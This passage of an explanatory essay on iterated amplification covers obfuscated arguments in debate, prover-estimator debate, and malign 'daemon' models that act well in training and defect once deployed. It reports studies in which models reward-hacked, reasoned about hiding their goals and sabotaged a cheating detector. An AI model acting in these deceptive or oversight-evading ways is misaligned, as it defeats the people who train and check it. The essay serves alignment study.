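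In its next, simpler experiment, Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Ought (2020) found that people who saw only the main claim could not tell true claims from false ones better than chance, while checks of arguments one or two levels deep did better. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

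*Solving math problems by relay* describes a small relay in which people took short turns at mathematical problems. One problem about primes turned out to need a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Some work can clearly be divided this way, though a test for primes is the sort of piece that programmers already know to look for.

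These results are discouraging for anyone who hoped that decomposition would come naturally, but they don't settle the argument with Yudkowsky, because the participants had little time or practice, the material was easy, and nobody asked them to invent anything. Ought also tried automating the decomposition with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The resulting system could search Google to answer the sub-questions, and it answered about 30 per cent of a set of multi-part factual questions. GPT-2 was much weaker than current models, so this figure is now mainly of historical interest.

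### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A more specific problem came from experiments on debate, a related proposal in which two AIs argue over an answer and a human decides who won. A debate explores just one path through a large tree of sub-questions. Researchers hoped that a dishonest debater would have to make a false claim somewhere, and the honest one would know where and steer the debate there.

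*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued over physics problems. Judges had to score five out of five on a critical reasoning test and miss at least one easy physics question, so that they could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problems themselves. The researchers countered several dishonest tactics by changing the rules, for example by making debaters state their claims explicitly to deal with evasive answers. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

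Such an argument is easy to construct in logic. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. They pick a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The honest debater can know that one of the two is false without knowing which. The dishonest debater then defends each assertion in the same way, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

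A more concrete example is a certain 617-digit number that a quick test can show is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some point and none above it. To say which claim is false, the honest debater would have to know where the factors lie. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this would fool a real judge, because the honest argument is visibly much easier to check than the dishonest one. They were more worried about the physics problems, where the two kinds of argument looked much alike. Two honest arguments already had around 30 steps each when less than half of the tree was complete. At the bottom of the tree, the debaters might disagree over whether something was certain or only 96 per cent likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side.

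This is Yudkowsky's composition problem again, but applied to truth rather than good intentions, since the whole can be false even when almost every part is sound. Barnes and Christiano thought it might seriously limit iterated amplification too. A node may split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree can look just like a good one unless someone expands all of it. The model could simply be guessing, but a malign model could use the same uncertainty to avoid detection.

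The finding also weakened the case for universality. Experts are often right to be confident about things they couldn't justify with a written argument that a layperson can check, because they rely on concepts and instincts built from experience. Earlier theory had suggested that debate could settle questions whose full arguments are far too long for anyone to write down, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

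It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. A reader asked whether other experts could spot the flaws in the physics arguments and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Prover-estimator debate

The most developed response so far changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't need to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

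1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability looks wrong, and bets on whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that sub-claim and continues in the same way until a human can judge the claim directly.

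At each level, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with the previous probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the opposite direction. At the last level, human judgement replaces the new probabilities. The stakes are higher at deeper levels, so an honest prover who loses points early can win them back.

Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator will be wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover uses the same strategy at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover no longer gains by hiding the flaw from everyone, because it also needs to know where the flaw is.

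The main theorem bounds the prover's payoff in terms of d, the number of rounds, and ρ, which measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its sub-claims. Under the assumptions below, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover gets right, plus a small margin. A prover who is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier proof that came from its definition of sensitivity.

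The honest prover's guarantee requires that the prover can answer every sub-question its argument raises and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each sub-claim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ per cent chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true is more fragile, with a ρ of 10. Many mathematical proofs are like this, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check the mathematics while debate is used for looser evidence.

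The size of ρ determines whether the method saves any work. In a tree with ten sub-claims per node and three rounds, checking paths at random would take around 1,000 debates to find a single flaw. With a ρ of 4, a useful training signal appears after about 64 debates (4 × 4 × 4). With a ρ of 10, there is no saving. The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument should lose even if it is correct. This errs on the side of safety, but it also rejects some true answers.

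The estimator also has to be practical to run. The computation it needs rises with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each node. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits narrow trees. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, since the construction uses the correct answers at every step. Training would have to find it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left experiments with language models to future work. One reader who admired the mathematics didn't think the result should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that split up questions.

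Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that honesty is advantageous on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The guarantee also doesn't cover an expert who knows an answer from long experience but can't answer every sub-question that a full argument would raise.

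## How could a distilled model be malign when its teacher is not?

Distillation trains a model to copy the tree's answers, but this doesn't determine why the model gives them. The model might reason as the tree does, or it might have a different goal and copy the answers because doing so serves that goal for now. In the second case the model is malign, even if everyone in the tree meant well.

### Good answers for the wrong reason

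*Open question* (Christiano, 2018), an informal post from May 2018, describes how this might happen. A user searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, intending to rely on it in future. The search may return a daemon that chooses its outputs for their effects, and predicts well because it has realised that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may start making "predictions" that benefit itself at the user's expense.

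Suppose a model is trained on the tree's answers to thousands of questions about city finances. A faithful model predicts the tree's answer and gives it. A daemon whose goal is for a certain firm to win tram contracts can make the same prediction. It gives the tree's answer as long as it judges that it is in training, because training would alter it if it answered differently, so both models get the same marks. The daemon answers differently only when it detects a sign that its answer will affect a real contract, such as a date later than any in the training data. It then gives the city's interest rate as 4.5 per cent instead of 3.

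Training could produce a daemon instead of a faithful model because nobody designs the inside of a neural network. Training adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time, in whatever direction improves its answers. Many different goals would lead a sufficiently capable process to answer well during training, and few of them amount to faithful copying. But a daemon also needs extra computation to keep deciding whether to behave. Much of the later argument is about which of these considerations matters more.

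Christiano didn't know whether the problem was real. That uncertainty itself worried him, because he wanted a strong argument that alignment was solved, not just a method that seemed to work. He was fairly convinced that daemons would arise in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. He suspected that they also arise in more realistic kinds of learning.

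### One model in every node

A daemon in an ordinary AI assistant affects the assistant's users. In iterated amplification, a daemon could also affect later models, because the distilled model fills every node of the next tree and the next model learns from that tree's answers. The daemon would be in every node of every run, whereas a chance failure affects only an occasional node.

The copies could act together without exchanging messages, because each would look for the same sign that training was over and draw the same conclusion from it. A vote among copies is therefore a poor defence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about handing safety research to AI agents, and lists shared weights, data and training among the reasons AI mistakes may be more correlated than human ones.

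The human at the top is a different kind of mind, but reads only ten answers. Christiano's inductive argument would also fail, because a daemon that gets through one round would help train and check all its successors.

### X-and-only-X

In March 2018, Yudkowsky named a more general difficulty "X-and-only-X". X is easy to test, but the designer wants a system optimised for X and nothing else, which is much harder to test.

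His example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program, check that it solves the cube and count its moves, so it is easy to train an AI to write such programs. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals. It would still get full marks, because the test checks only how well it solves the cube. No one could write a test for every unwanted behavior, because there are endless possibilities.

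Yudkowsky thought this would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A team that wants X and doesn't mind what else it gets can simply use the test to train a model with reinforcement learning, but a team that wants X and nothing else has new problems to solve. He thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would add two years to a careful project.

Christiano described the mechanism slightly differently. He said that reinforcement learning optimises an agent only for X, but the resulting agent may itself optimise for Y, in which case its actions serve both X and Y.

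Exact imitation would avoid the problem. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person has that person's properties and no others, so it can't contain a hidden Y. Yudkowsky considered exact imitation a genuinely different approach, and it was a large part of why he was still excited about Christiano's work. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would work, but he didn't think it was plausible and wasn't relying on it.

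### How exact does the copy have to be?

The safety of an imperfect copy depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a model that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, if everyone knew this was the only difference. He had much less confidence in a model whose outputs were only close to Christiano's by some numerical measure, because a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with small changes. Passing for human in conversation would not rule out unwanted behavior that people can't detect.

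He also argued that imitating something exactly takes more ability than the original has. Building a program that beats Shuusaku, the great nineteenth-century Go player, is easier than building one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A model that imitated a person for a whole day, well enough to stay kind and sensible as part of a vast bureaucracy, would probably have to be smarter than the person.

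That makes the scheme look circular to Yudkowsky. If the learner has to be that powerful, its builders already have a dangerous AI before they have anything to keep it safe, and it may be clever enough to deceive them. They couldn't let it choose which questions to ask people, since it might use the questions for its own ends. If they use a weaker learner, the imitation gets worse and may no longer be intelligent, human or reliably well-meaning. He added that each round of distillation would have to imitate a group of earlier imitations, so the good intentions would have to survive repeated copying.

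Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation. He hoped to make only harmless errors likely. His imitators would "mess up all over the place", but they wouldn't contain any process that worked toward a bad goal, and amplification would have to make up for their incompetence. The scheme therefore allows for imperfect imitation, but it needs some way to tell whether a model is merely less competent than its teacher or is pursuing a different goal.

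### Informed oversight

Christiano's answer to X-and-only-X had two parts. Informed oversight is meant to reveal when an agent has chosen an action for its bad side effect. A smarter overseer judges the action and gets some insight into the agent's reasoning. For instance, the agent might share its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, with a second model that produces explanations. In iterated amplification, the smarter overseer would be an amplified version of the previous model.

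Even a very clever overseer can miss an agent's bad behaviour if the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. Christiano used the example of an AI artist that might plagiarise. If the agent copies an obscure painting, it knows where the picture came from, but an overseer who has never seen the original may admire the result. Christiano therefore wanted an overseer that knows everything the agent knows, an idea he later developed into universality.

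Christiano explained that people who make a sophisticated decision usually understand why it should work, unless they were lucky or found it through a very powerful search. People who judge someone else's decision don't have that advantage. Imitation removes part of the difficulty, because the tree's answers already define what the model should do. But Christiano thought informed oversight would still be necessary to check that the model had learned to give those answers for the right reasons.

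The tram daemon shows how hard this is for an overseer. During training the model correctly puts the interest rate at 3 per cent, so the overseer would have to discover that it gave the right answer for a bad reason. If the overseer can't, somebody has to find out what the model would do in situations that training never included.

The second part, worst-case training, which Christiano also called reliability, is meant to do that. It would involve searching for situations in which the model is likely to behave badly, proving that there aren't any, or making the model's workings clear enough to rule them out. Christiano thought both parts were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

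### A million predictors

An earlier idea was to train many models and let them check one another. As Yudkowsky understood it from their conversations, the plan worked as follows:

1. Train a million smart predictors of human behaviour, varied enough that at least one of them simply wants to predict faithfully.
2. Compare their predictions and look for cases where they differ substantially.
3. In those cases, find out what a real human does.
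4. Discard the predictors that were wrong, and continue whenever new disagreements appear.

A daemon gains nothing by behaving well at first, because whenever it first lies, its prediction will differ from the faithful model's, and the designers can then stop and ask a human.

In the simplest case, each predictor gives one definite answer and the human would always answer a given question the same way. Every disagreement then eliminates at least one predictor, so 999,999 human answers would be enough to get rid of every bad one.

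People don't write the same thing every time, so a predictor has to spread its probability over many possible messages. A daemon can move a little of that probability onto messages of its own. Yudkowsky estimated how long it would take to catch a daemon that did this sparingly. He imagined a tree that sends 10¹⁵ messages and supposed that an attacker could corrupt its output by tampering with 10⁹ of them. The daemon would then need to put only a millionth of its probability on false messages.

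Whenever a human writes a genuine message, the daemon turns out to have given it slightly too little probability. If the faithful model gave the message probability p, the daemon gave it p × (1 − 10⁻⁶). After n genuine messages, the odds in favour of the faithful model have grown by a factor of

1 / (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(n / 1,000,000).

A million samples therefore multiply the odds by e, or about 2.7. Since e⁷ is about 1,100, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes roughly seven million samples. Each sample is a day of human thought, so that is about 28,000 years of work at 250 days a year.

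The daemons can also gamble by making lopsided bets on unpredictable details. A predictor that does this will usually lose, but about one in a thousand could gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage by luck, or a thousand among a million predictors. To overcome their lead as well, the designers need odds of a million to one, which takes about 14 million samples. Yudkowsky suspected that they might need 14 million samples for each bad predictor, though he said he could be wrong.

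Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could make the comparison. A human's exact words are always very improbable, and a table giving the probability of every possible message would be too large for any computer. Current language models remove part of this difficulty because they can calculate the probability of a particular text without listing all the others, but they don't reduce the number of human samples in his estimate.

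Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, the number of samples for each bad predictor needn't grow with the size of the problem. He called this tricky mathematics and thought it much less frightening than the other difficulties. He was more concerned about the computation needed to run a million models. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed".

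One way to reduce the computation was an implicit ensemble, a single system that represents a huge number of predictors without running each one. By March 2018 Christiano had become quite pessimistic about this approach too, partly because he no longer thought a million predictors would be enough. The approach fails if none of the predictors is faithful, and training many models in similar ways is not guaranteed to produce even one that is. He had become more optimistic about methods that examine a single model closely.

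### Is the smallest solution free of daemons?

If a daemon has to do extra work, designers might be able to eliminate it by requiring a model that does no unnecessary computation. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops, so the number of gates measures all the work it does.

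He argued informally that it can't. A daemon reasons about whether to predict well, and during training it always concludes that it should. A circuit that skipped this reasoning and always tried to predict well would be smaller, would predict equally well, and could never switch to predicting badly.

Real training doesn't look for the smallest circuit, and Christiano didn't think the question was very important in itself. He hoped that answering it would produce ideas for harder cases. One obstacle was that nobody had a precise definition of a daemon. Another was that the daemon and the useful calculation can be too tangled to separate, perhaps because the daemon is encrypted. There would then be no efficient way to turn the circuit into a smaller one, which rules out the most natural kind of proof. A reader pointed out that the proof only has to show that a smaller circuit exists, not give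 a quick way to find it.

Readers also proposed counterexamples. One drew on human evolution, which selected for having descendants but gave people desires for things that used to lead to descendants, such as tasty food and friends. A small circuit might likewise do best by aiming directly at useful intermediate goals, because working everything out from the final goal takes a lot of calculation. It would then keep pursuing those intermediate goals in situations where they no longer helped.

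Christiano accepted the point and separated two kinds of daemon. He called the evolutionary kind "upstream" because it pursues something that tends to produce the intended result. A "downstream" daemon pursues something else and produces the intended result as a means to get it, like the model with the tram contracts. His argument about the smallest circuit applied only to downstream daemons. He thought upstream daemons were much more likely but easier to deal with, since testing in a wider range of situations can expose them. But as upstream daemons become more capable, they may learn to behave well in tests, which would make them downstream daemons.

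Another reader imagined a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games, so it plays like a weaker character at first. Any circuit that predicts the early games must simulate that character, and its predictions will then mislead its owner in the later games.

The most ingenious counterexample concerned a circuit that has to predict what Christiano would say after a given number of steps of thought, up to some maximum, say 100. The obvious design simulates 100 steps in a row and has a selector that picks the answer from the right one. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always takes the last answer. That gives the simulated Christiano extra time. Suppose he has decided never to change his answer during the extra steps if the question could possibly come from training. The smaller circuit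 will pass every test, and he can use the spare time to plot on any question that he is sure comes from outside training. (One could reply that a still smaller circuit might leave out the part of him that plots.)

Christiano expected that any theorem would have to assume the problem is "generic", to exclude tasks that already contain a goal-seeking agent. That exclusion would be awkward for iterated amplification, because its models have to predict how people, or groups of people, would think.

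### Hubinger's argument for no

Hubinger gave a different reason for doubt in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019), which he wrote at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano. He accepted that a daemon loses time by checking whether training has ended. But the smallest circuit may itself contain a learning process, and that process may produce a daemon. His argument has four steps:

1. Assume that, for some varied set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by learning. It searches for a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it. Sorting images into categories after seeing some labelled examples could be a task of this kind.
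2. Assume that on at least one of those tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into one larger task. A circuit solves the larger task to a given standard exactly when it meets that standard on average across the original set, so the smallest circuit is the same as before.
4. That circuit runs a deceptive policy in one part of the larger task. There is therefore a single task whose smallest solution is deceptive.

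The smallest circuit in this argument isn't malign itself. It searches for a policy that works, but the quickest search doesn't necessarily find the quickest policy, because the pressure for efficiency applies to the circuit and not to the policy it finds. For example, the circuit may search for simple policies, and a simple policy may be a short program that optimises very powerfully for the wrong goal.

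One reader noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so any other property would work equally well. It doesn't use the assumption about searching either. The proof shows that two open problems are equivalent: whether the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, and whether the smallest circuit for a single task can be deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had made it, but said he had included the story about learning to make the assumptions plausible.

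Shah doubted the first assumption. He argued that people use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write down a good method directly. If the aim is the smallest or fastest possible solution, he saw no reason why it wouldn't contain the finished method, or a collection of very good shortcuts, rather than a learning process. Hubinger replied that for a large enough set of tasks, storing all the solutions takes more space than storing a procedure for finding them. He thought it would be hard, for instance, to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve more efficiently than by repeatedly stepping downhill. Shah agreed that a giant table of answers would do worse than general-purpose search, but he still expected shortcuts to do better.

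Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing reason to answer no. He then asked whether the search for small circuits ever causes deception itself, or whether the cause is always some other search inside the circuit. If the cause is always the inner search, a penalty on computation could still help, as long as the model had a reason to apply the same penalty to anything it learned internally. Hubinger left open how to give the model that reason.

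Both of his assumptions remain unproved, and neither is about the kind of training developers use. A neural network usually stays the same size while it learns, so training doesn't reward it for using fewer gates. A later critic argued that search isn't the most efficient way for modern networks to do modern tasks, and that we therefore shouldn't expect training to favour it. The theory gives little reason to hope that efficiency alone will remove daemons, but it doesn't show that training will produce them.

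### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that worries of this kind are mostly mistaken. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had such control. A model that did both would be such a bad imitation of a human that anyone could tell the difference. Since training pushes an advanced imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, they argue that the burden of proof is on those who think it would end in catastrophe.

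They then respond to six arguments for the opposite view. The most relevant here concerns deceptive alignment, a term Hubinger and his co-authors introduced in 2019 for when a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a daemon would have the right beliefs. It would have to think of itself as part of a computer on Earth, with a future after training. But it only needs to help produce the next prediction, so nothing in its experience requires it to expect its actions to have effects beyond the current calculation. A simpler view of its situation would fit everything it has observed. Because it has to predict people, it might know a great deal about the outside world but not apply any of that knowledge to its own actions.

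This is less reassuring for models whose training data includes thousands of pages about how developers train and deploy similar models. These models can learn about deployment from that text instead of having to infer it from their own experience. However, a model can know about deployment without having a goal that depends on it.

Their other objection is that training would gradually remove the daemon. Some part of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the daemon only ever approves that part's answer. The network would therefore perform better if training replaced the daemon with a fixed "yes" or put its parameters to a more useful purpose. The daemon can't prevent this, because it can only approve the answer or not, which gives it very little control over how training adjusts a large number of parameters.

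This is close to Christiano's argument about the smallest circuit, applied to ordinary training. Cohen and Hutter admit that it isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The same weights might both imitate the human and run the daemon. Even then, they expect the daemon to fade, just as a network trained on pictures and music would gradually forget the music if it then saw only pictures. They offer no experiment to show how quickly this would happen, and a daemon that fades slowly could survive until the end of training.

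Cohen and Hutter also criticize Yudkowsky's 2023 argument that a model able to simulate a person who plans must itself contain the ability to plan. They reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A model might predict the emails that someone would send to get computers manufactured, but no computers will be made unless something sends those emails.

Cohen and Hutter also reject Christiano's 2016 argument about idealised predictors. Such a predictor would consider every possible explanation of its data, including that intelligent beings in another universe were producing the data so that they could slip in a well-timed false prediction and gain influence over our world. Christiano thought this might be a real problem, though he didn't claim it was likely in the systems people will build. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to choose which world to imitate,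 and that an explanation which makes the same choice without any beings is always simpler.

Cohen and Hutter's basic argument is persuasive for a model that copies one person in familiar circumstances, but less so for iterated amplification, where the model learns to copy a huge group. No individual has ever taken over the world, but that is little evidence about what a billion copies of Hugh might do. Critics point out that even for one person, the record is evidence only that nobody has had the power to take over, and some people might well use that power if they had it. Cohen and Hutter also set out to rule out only human extinction, so many smaller malign failures, like the crooked tram contract, remain possible.

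The conclusion also doesn't cover most current models, which go through reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find that this penalty isn't a reliable safeguard. A predictor that is unsure what a person would do has to give strange actions some probability, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that. They propose instead tying the agent to an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain, much as the million predictors would call on a human when they disagreed. Christiano's preferred form of distillation also maximised the overseer's approval, so his scheme has the same weakness unless informed oversight works.

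*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* argues for imitation but acknowledges that "inner optimization problems" still need a solution. The model has to learn to simulate the person properly and keep doing so in new situations, which the post concedes is hard.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Experiments have since shown that training can unintentionally make a model malign. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to end a program early so that the tests appeared to pass.

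The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to cheating. It was willing to cooperate with malicious users, and it reasoned about hiding its real goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12 per cent of attempts. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks.

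This is good evidence for Christiano's distrust of proxies, since the problem started with a score that the model could fake. It is weaker evidence about imitation, because the model learned from rewards rather than by copying a well-behaved teacher. The researchers had also made cheating more likely by describing the tricks in advance.

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, published in February 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment*, comes closer to distillation. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, so there was no reward to exploit. The trained model then gave malign answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions.

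The teacher in that experiment looked malicious, because it gave people unsafe code without telling them. In a comparison where the user had asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, the model learned to write similar code but didn't become broadly misaligned. What the model learned seems to have depended on both the code and what the examples suggested about their author's intentions. A well-meaning tree that made the same harmful mistake often enough could therefore produce examples that suggest malice, and a model trained on them could become malign even though the teacher's failure was benign.

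## Can redundancy make rare malign behaviour rarer?

A distilled model might turn malign only occasionally. This might be acceptable in a system that makes one decision, but a large tree makes many. If each decision has a 1 per cent chance of being malign, and one malign decision spoils the result, ten decisions fail with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses these numbers to explain how combining agents can make them more capable but less reliable. In the 1,111-node tree, with a risk of only 0.1 per cent per node, about two runs in three would contain a malign node.

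Distillation can then pass the higher failure rate on to the next model. If each new model fails as often as the ten-decision system it learned from, a failure rate of 1 per cent becomes 9.6 per cent after one round, 63 per cent after two and more than 99.9 per cent after three. These figures are pessimistic, since nodes higher in the tree may catch a bad answer from the bottom. But Christiano warned that even an exponentially small risk could soon grow to near certainty.

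On 20 October 2016 he proposed a remedy, reliability amplification, which combines copies of a usually good agent to make bad decisions less likely. The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers run a calculation three times and take the majority answer. This triples the computation, but if each run goes wrong independently with a small probability ε, the majority goes wrong about 3ε² of the time, so a 1 per cent error rate falls to about 0.03 per cent. Doing the same with agents that give open-ended answers is harder, especially if one of them is trying to mislead the others.

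### Three agents and a vote

Christiano treats an agent as a policy. Chance may affect which policy one gets, so he considers a probability distribution over policies. This distribution is ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from some benign distribution is at most ε. (The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.)

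Suppose we draw an agent from a bag. It is aligned with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The aim is to combine as many draws as necessary, within a time limit such as a day, into an agent that is δ-close to benign, where δ is much smaller than ε. The new agent should also be about as capable as the original.

For a single decision, Christiano's scheme works as follows:

1. Draw three agents from the bag.
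2. Let them discuss the decision for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Carry out the proposal with the most votes, choosing at random if there is a tie.

Let q be the probability that the group adopts a bad proposal when exactly one of its members is malign. Assume also that the group always fails if two or three members are malign. The possible cases are then:

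| Malign agents | Probability | Chance of a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)³ | 0 |
| One | 3ε(1 − ε)² | q |
| Two or three | 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ | 1 |

Multiplying each probability by the chance of a bad decision and adding the results gives

failure rate = 3εq(1 − ε)² + 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3εq + 3ε².

The εq term is multiplied by 3 because three agents give three chances to draw a malign one. The vote helps only if q is below about one third, the chance of choosing the malign proposal if the group picked one of the three at random. If ε is 1 per cent and q is 10 per cent, the failure rate falls to about 0.32 per cent. If q is 30 per cent, it falls only to 0.91 per cent, even though the group does three times the work.

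Christiano hoped that aligned agents would be at least somewhat better than chance at recognising one another or good actions. Even a small advantage could compound, because each group of three can act as a single member of a larger group. With q at 10 per cent, nine agents arranged this way would reduce a 1 per cent failure rate to about 0.1 per cent, as long as the larger group is equally good at spotting bad proposals.

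The effect of voting depends on where in the tree it takes place. Assume again that one malign node spoils the answer, and that each node in the 1,111-node tree has a 0.1 per cent risk of being malign. Each run of the whole tree then has a 67 per cent chance of being bad. Running the tree three times and voting on the final answers would raise the failure rate to about 77 per cent, because bad runs would usually be in the majority. Voting at every node would instead reduce the risk per node to 0.03 per cent and the risk for the tree to about 29 per cent. If good agents always recognised a bad proposal, the tree with voting at every node would fail only about once in 300 runs.

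Christiano added the vote to his code for ALBA, where it ran just before the step that imitated HCH. He then moved the problem from his list of things that would fail to his list of things that needed improvement.

### Agreeing on a good answer

Fault-tolerant computers can rely on a majority vote because a calculation usually has one correct result, so all the working machines agree. But a question about transit has many reasonable answers, so three honest planners may each give a different one.

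Christiano illustrated the difficulty with an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers have no way to agree, a group can't tell the bad answer from the rest, since it looks like another minority opinion. The error rate then stays at 1 per cent however many agents join the group. Reliability amplification therefore needs agents that can recognise good answers they wouldn't have thought of themselves, so the agents discuss their proposals and can approve more than one.

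A malign agent that is smarter than the others can exploit discussion between them. With three agents, the chance that at least one is malign is nearly 3ε. The malign agent may fail to get its own proposal adopted but still influence the choice between the other two. If it is no smarter than its colleagues, they can counteract this by favouring the better proposal. A much smarter agent could steer them toward whichever proposal will fail in a way too subtle for them to foresee. Two friendly humans who have to reach a decision with a malicious superintelligence probably could not prevent this. Christiano thought any scheme would probably need its agents to be roughly equal in ability.

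The discussion also takes time. A node with fifteen minutes for a task may have to spend five of them criticising other proposals, which leaves ten for its own. Christiano didn't know whether anything could make up for this loss.

### Plans that take many decisions

Redundancy is easier to apply to a single vote than to a long series of decisions. Suppose three agents have to plan a transit network step by step. One has a detailed plan for trams, one for buses and one for an underground railway, and all three plans are good. If the group chooses trams, only the tram planner knows what the early decisions were meant to lead to. If that agent later fails, the others may not know how to continue.

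Voting on each decision doesn't help if only one agent understands the plan. Christiano therefore required that, for any private plan or set of notes an agent could produce, the group be able to produce a shared version that does the same job. If one member fails, the others can then continue from the shared version. It would also be enough for any two agents to produce the shared version together, provided that the third could judge between them if they later disagreed.

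Language models have trouble with this kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 configurations with equal computing budgets. Teams did up to 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The researchers attributed this to communication, which used up the budget and left too little for reasoning. This is close to Christiano's worry about thinking time.

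They also measured how mistakes built up in the agents' working. Mistakes multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately with nobody checking, and by a factor of 4.4 in teams where a central coordinator checked results before combining them. These figures are for errors along the way, not wrong final answers, but they support checking each piece of work before another agent builds on it.

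### Can capability and reliability both improve?

Capability amplification makes a system more capable but less reliable, while reliability amplification does the opposite. Alternating them is useful only if the system ends up both more capable and more reliable than it started.

Suppose one round of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. One round of reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. After m rounds of capability amplification and n rounds of reliability amplification:

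- Capability has changed by mΔ′ − nΔ. This is a gain if m/n is greater than Δ/Δ′.
- The failure rate has changed by a factor of R′ᵐ/Rⁿ. It has fallen if m log R′ is less than n log R, which means that m/n is less than log R/log R′.

Some mixture of rounds satisfies both conditions only if Δ/Δ′ is less than log R/log R′. Rearranging gives Christiano's condition:

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Capability amplification has to gain more ability for each tenfold rise in the failure rate than reliability amplification loses for each tenfold fall.

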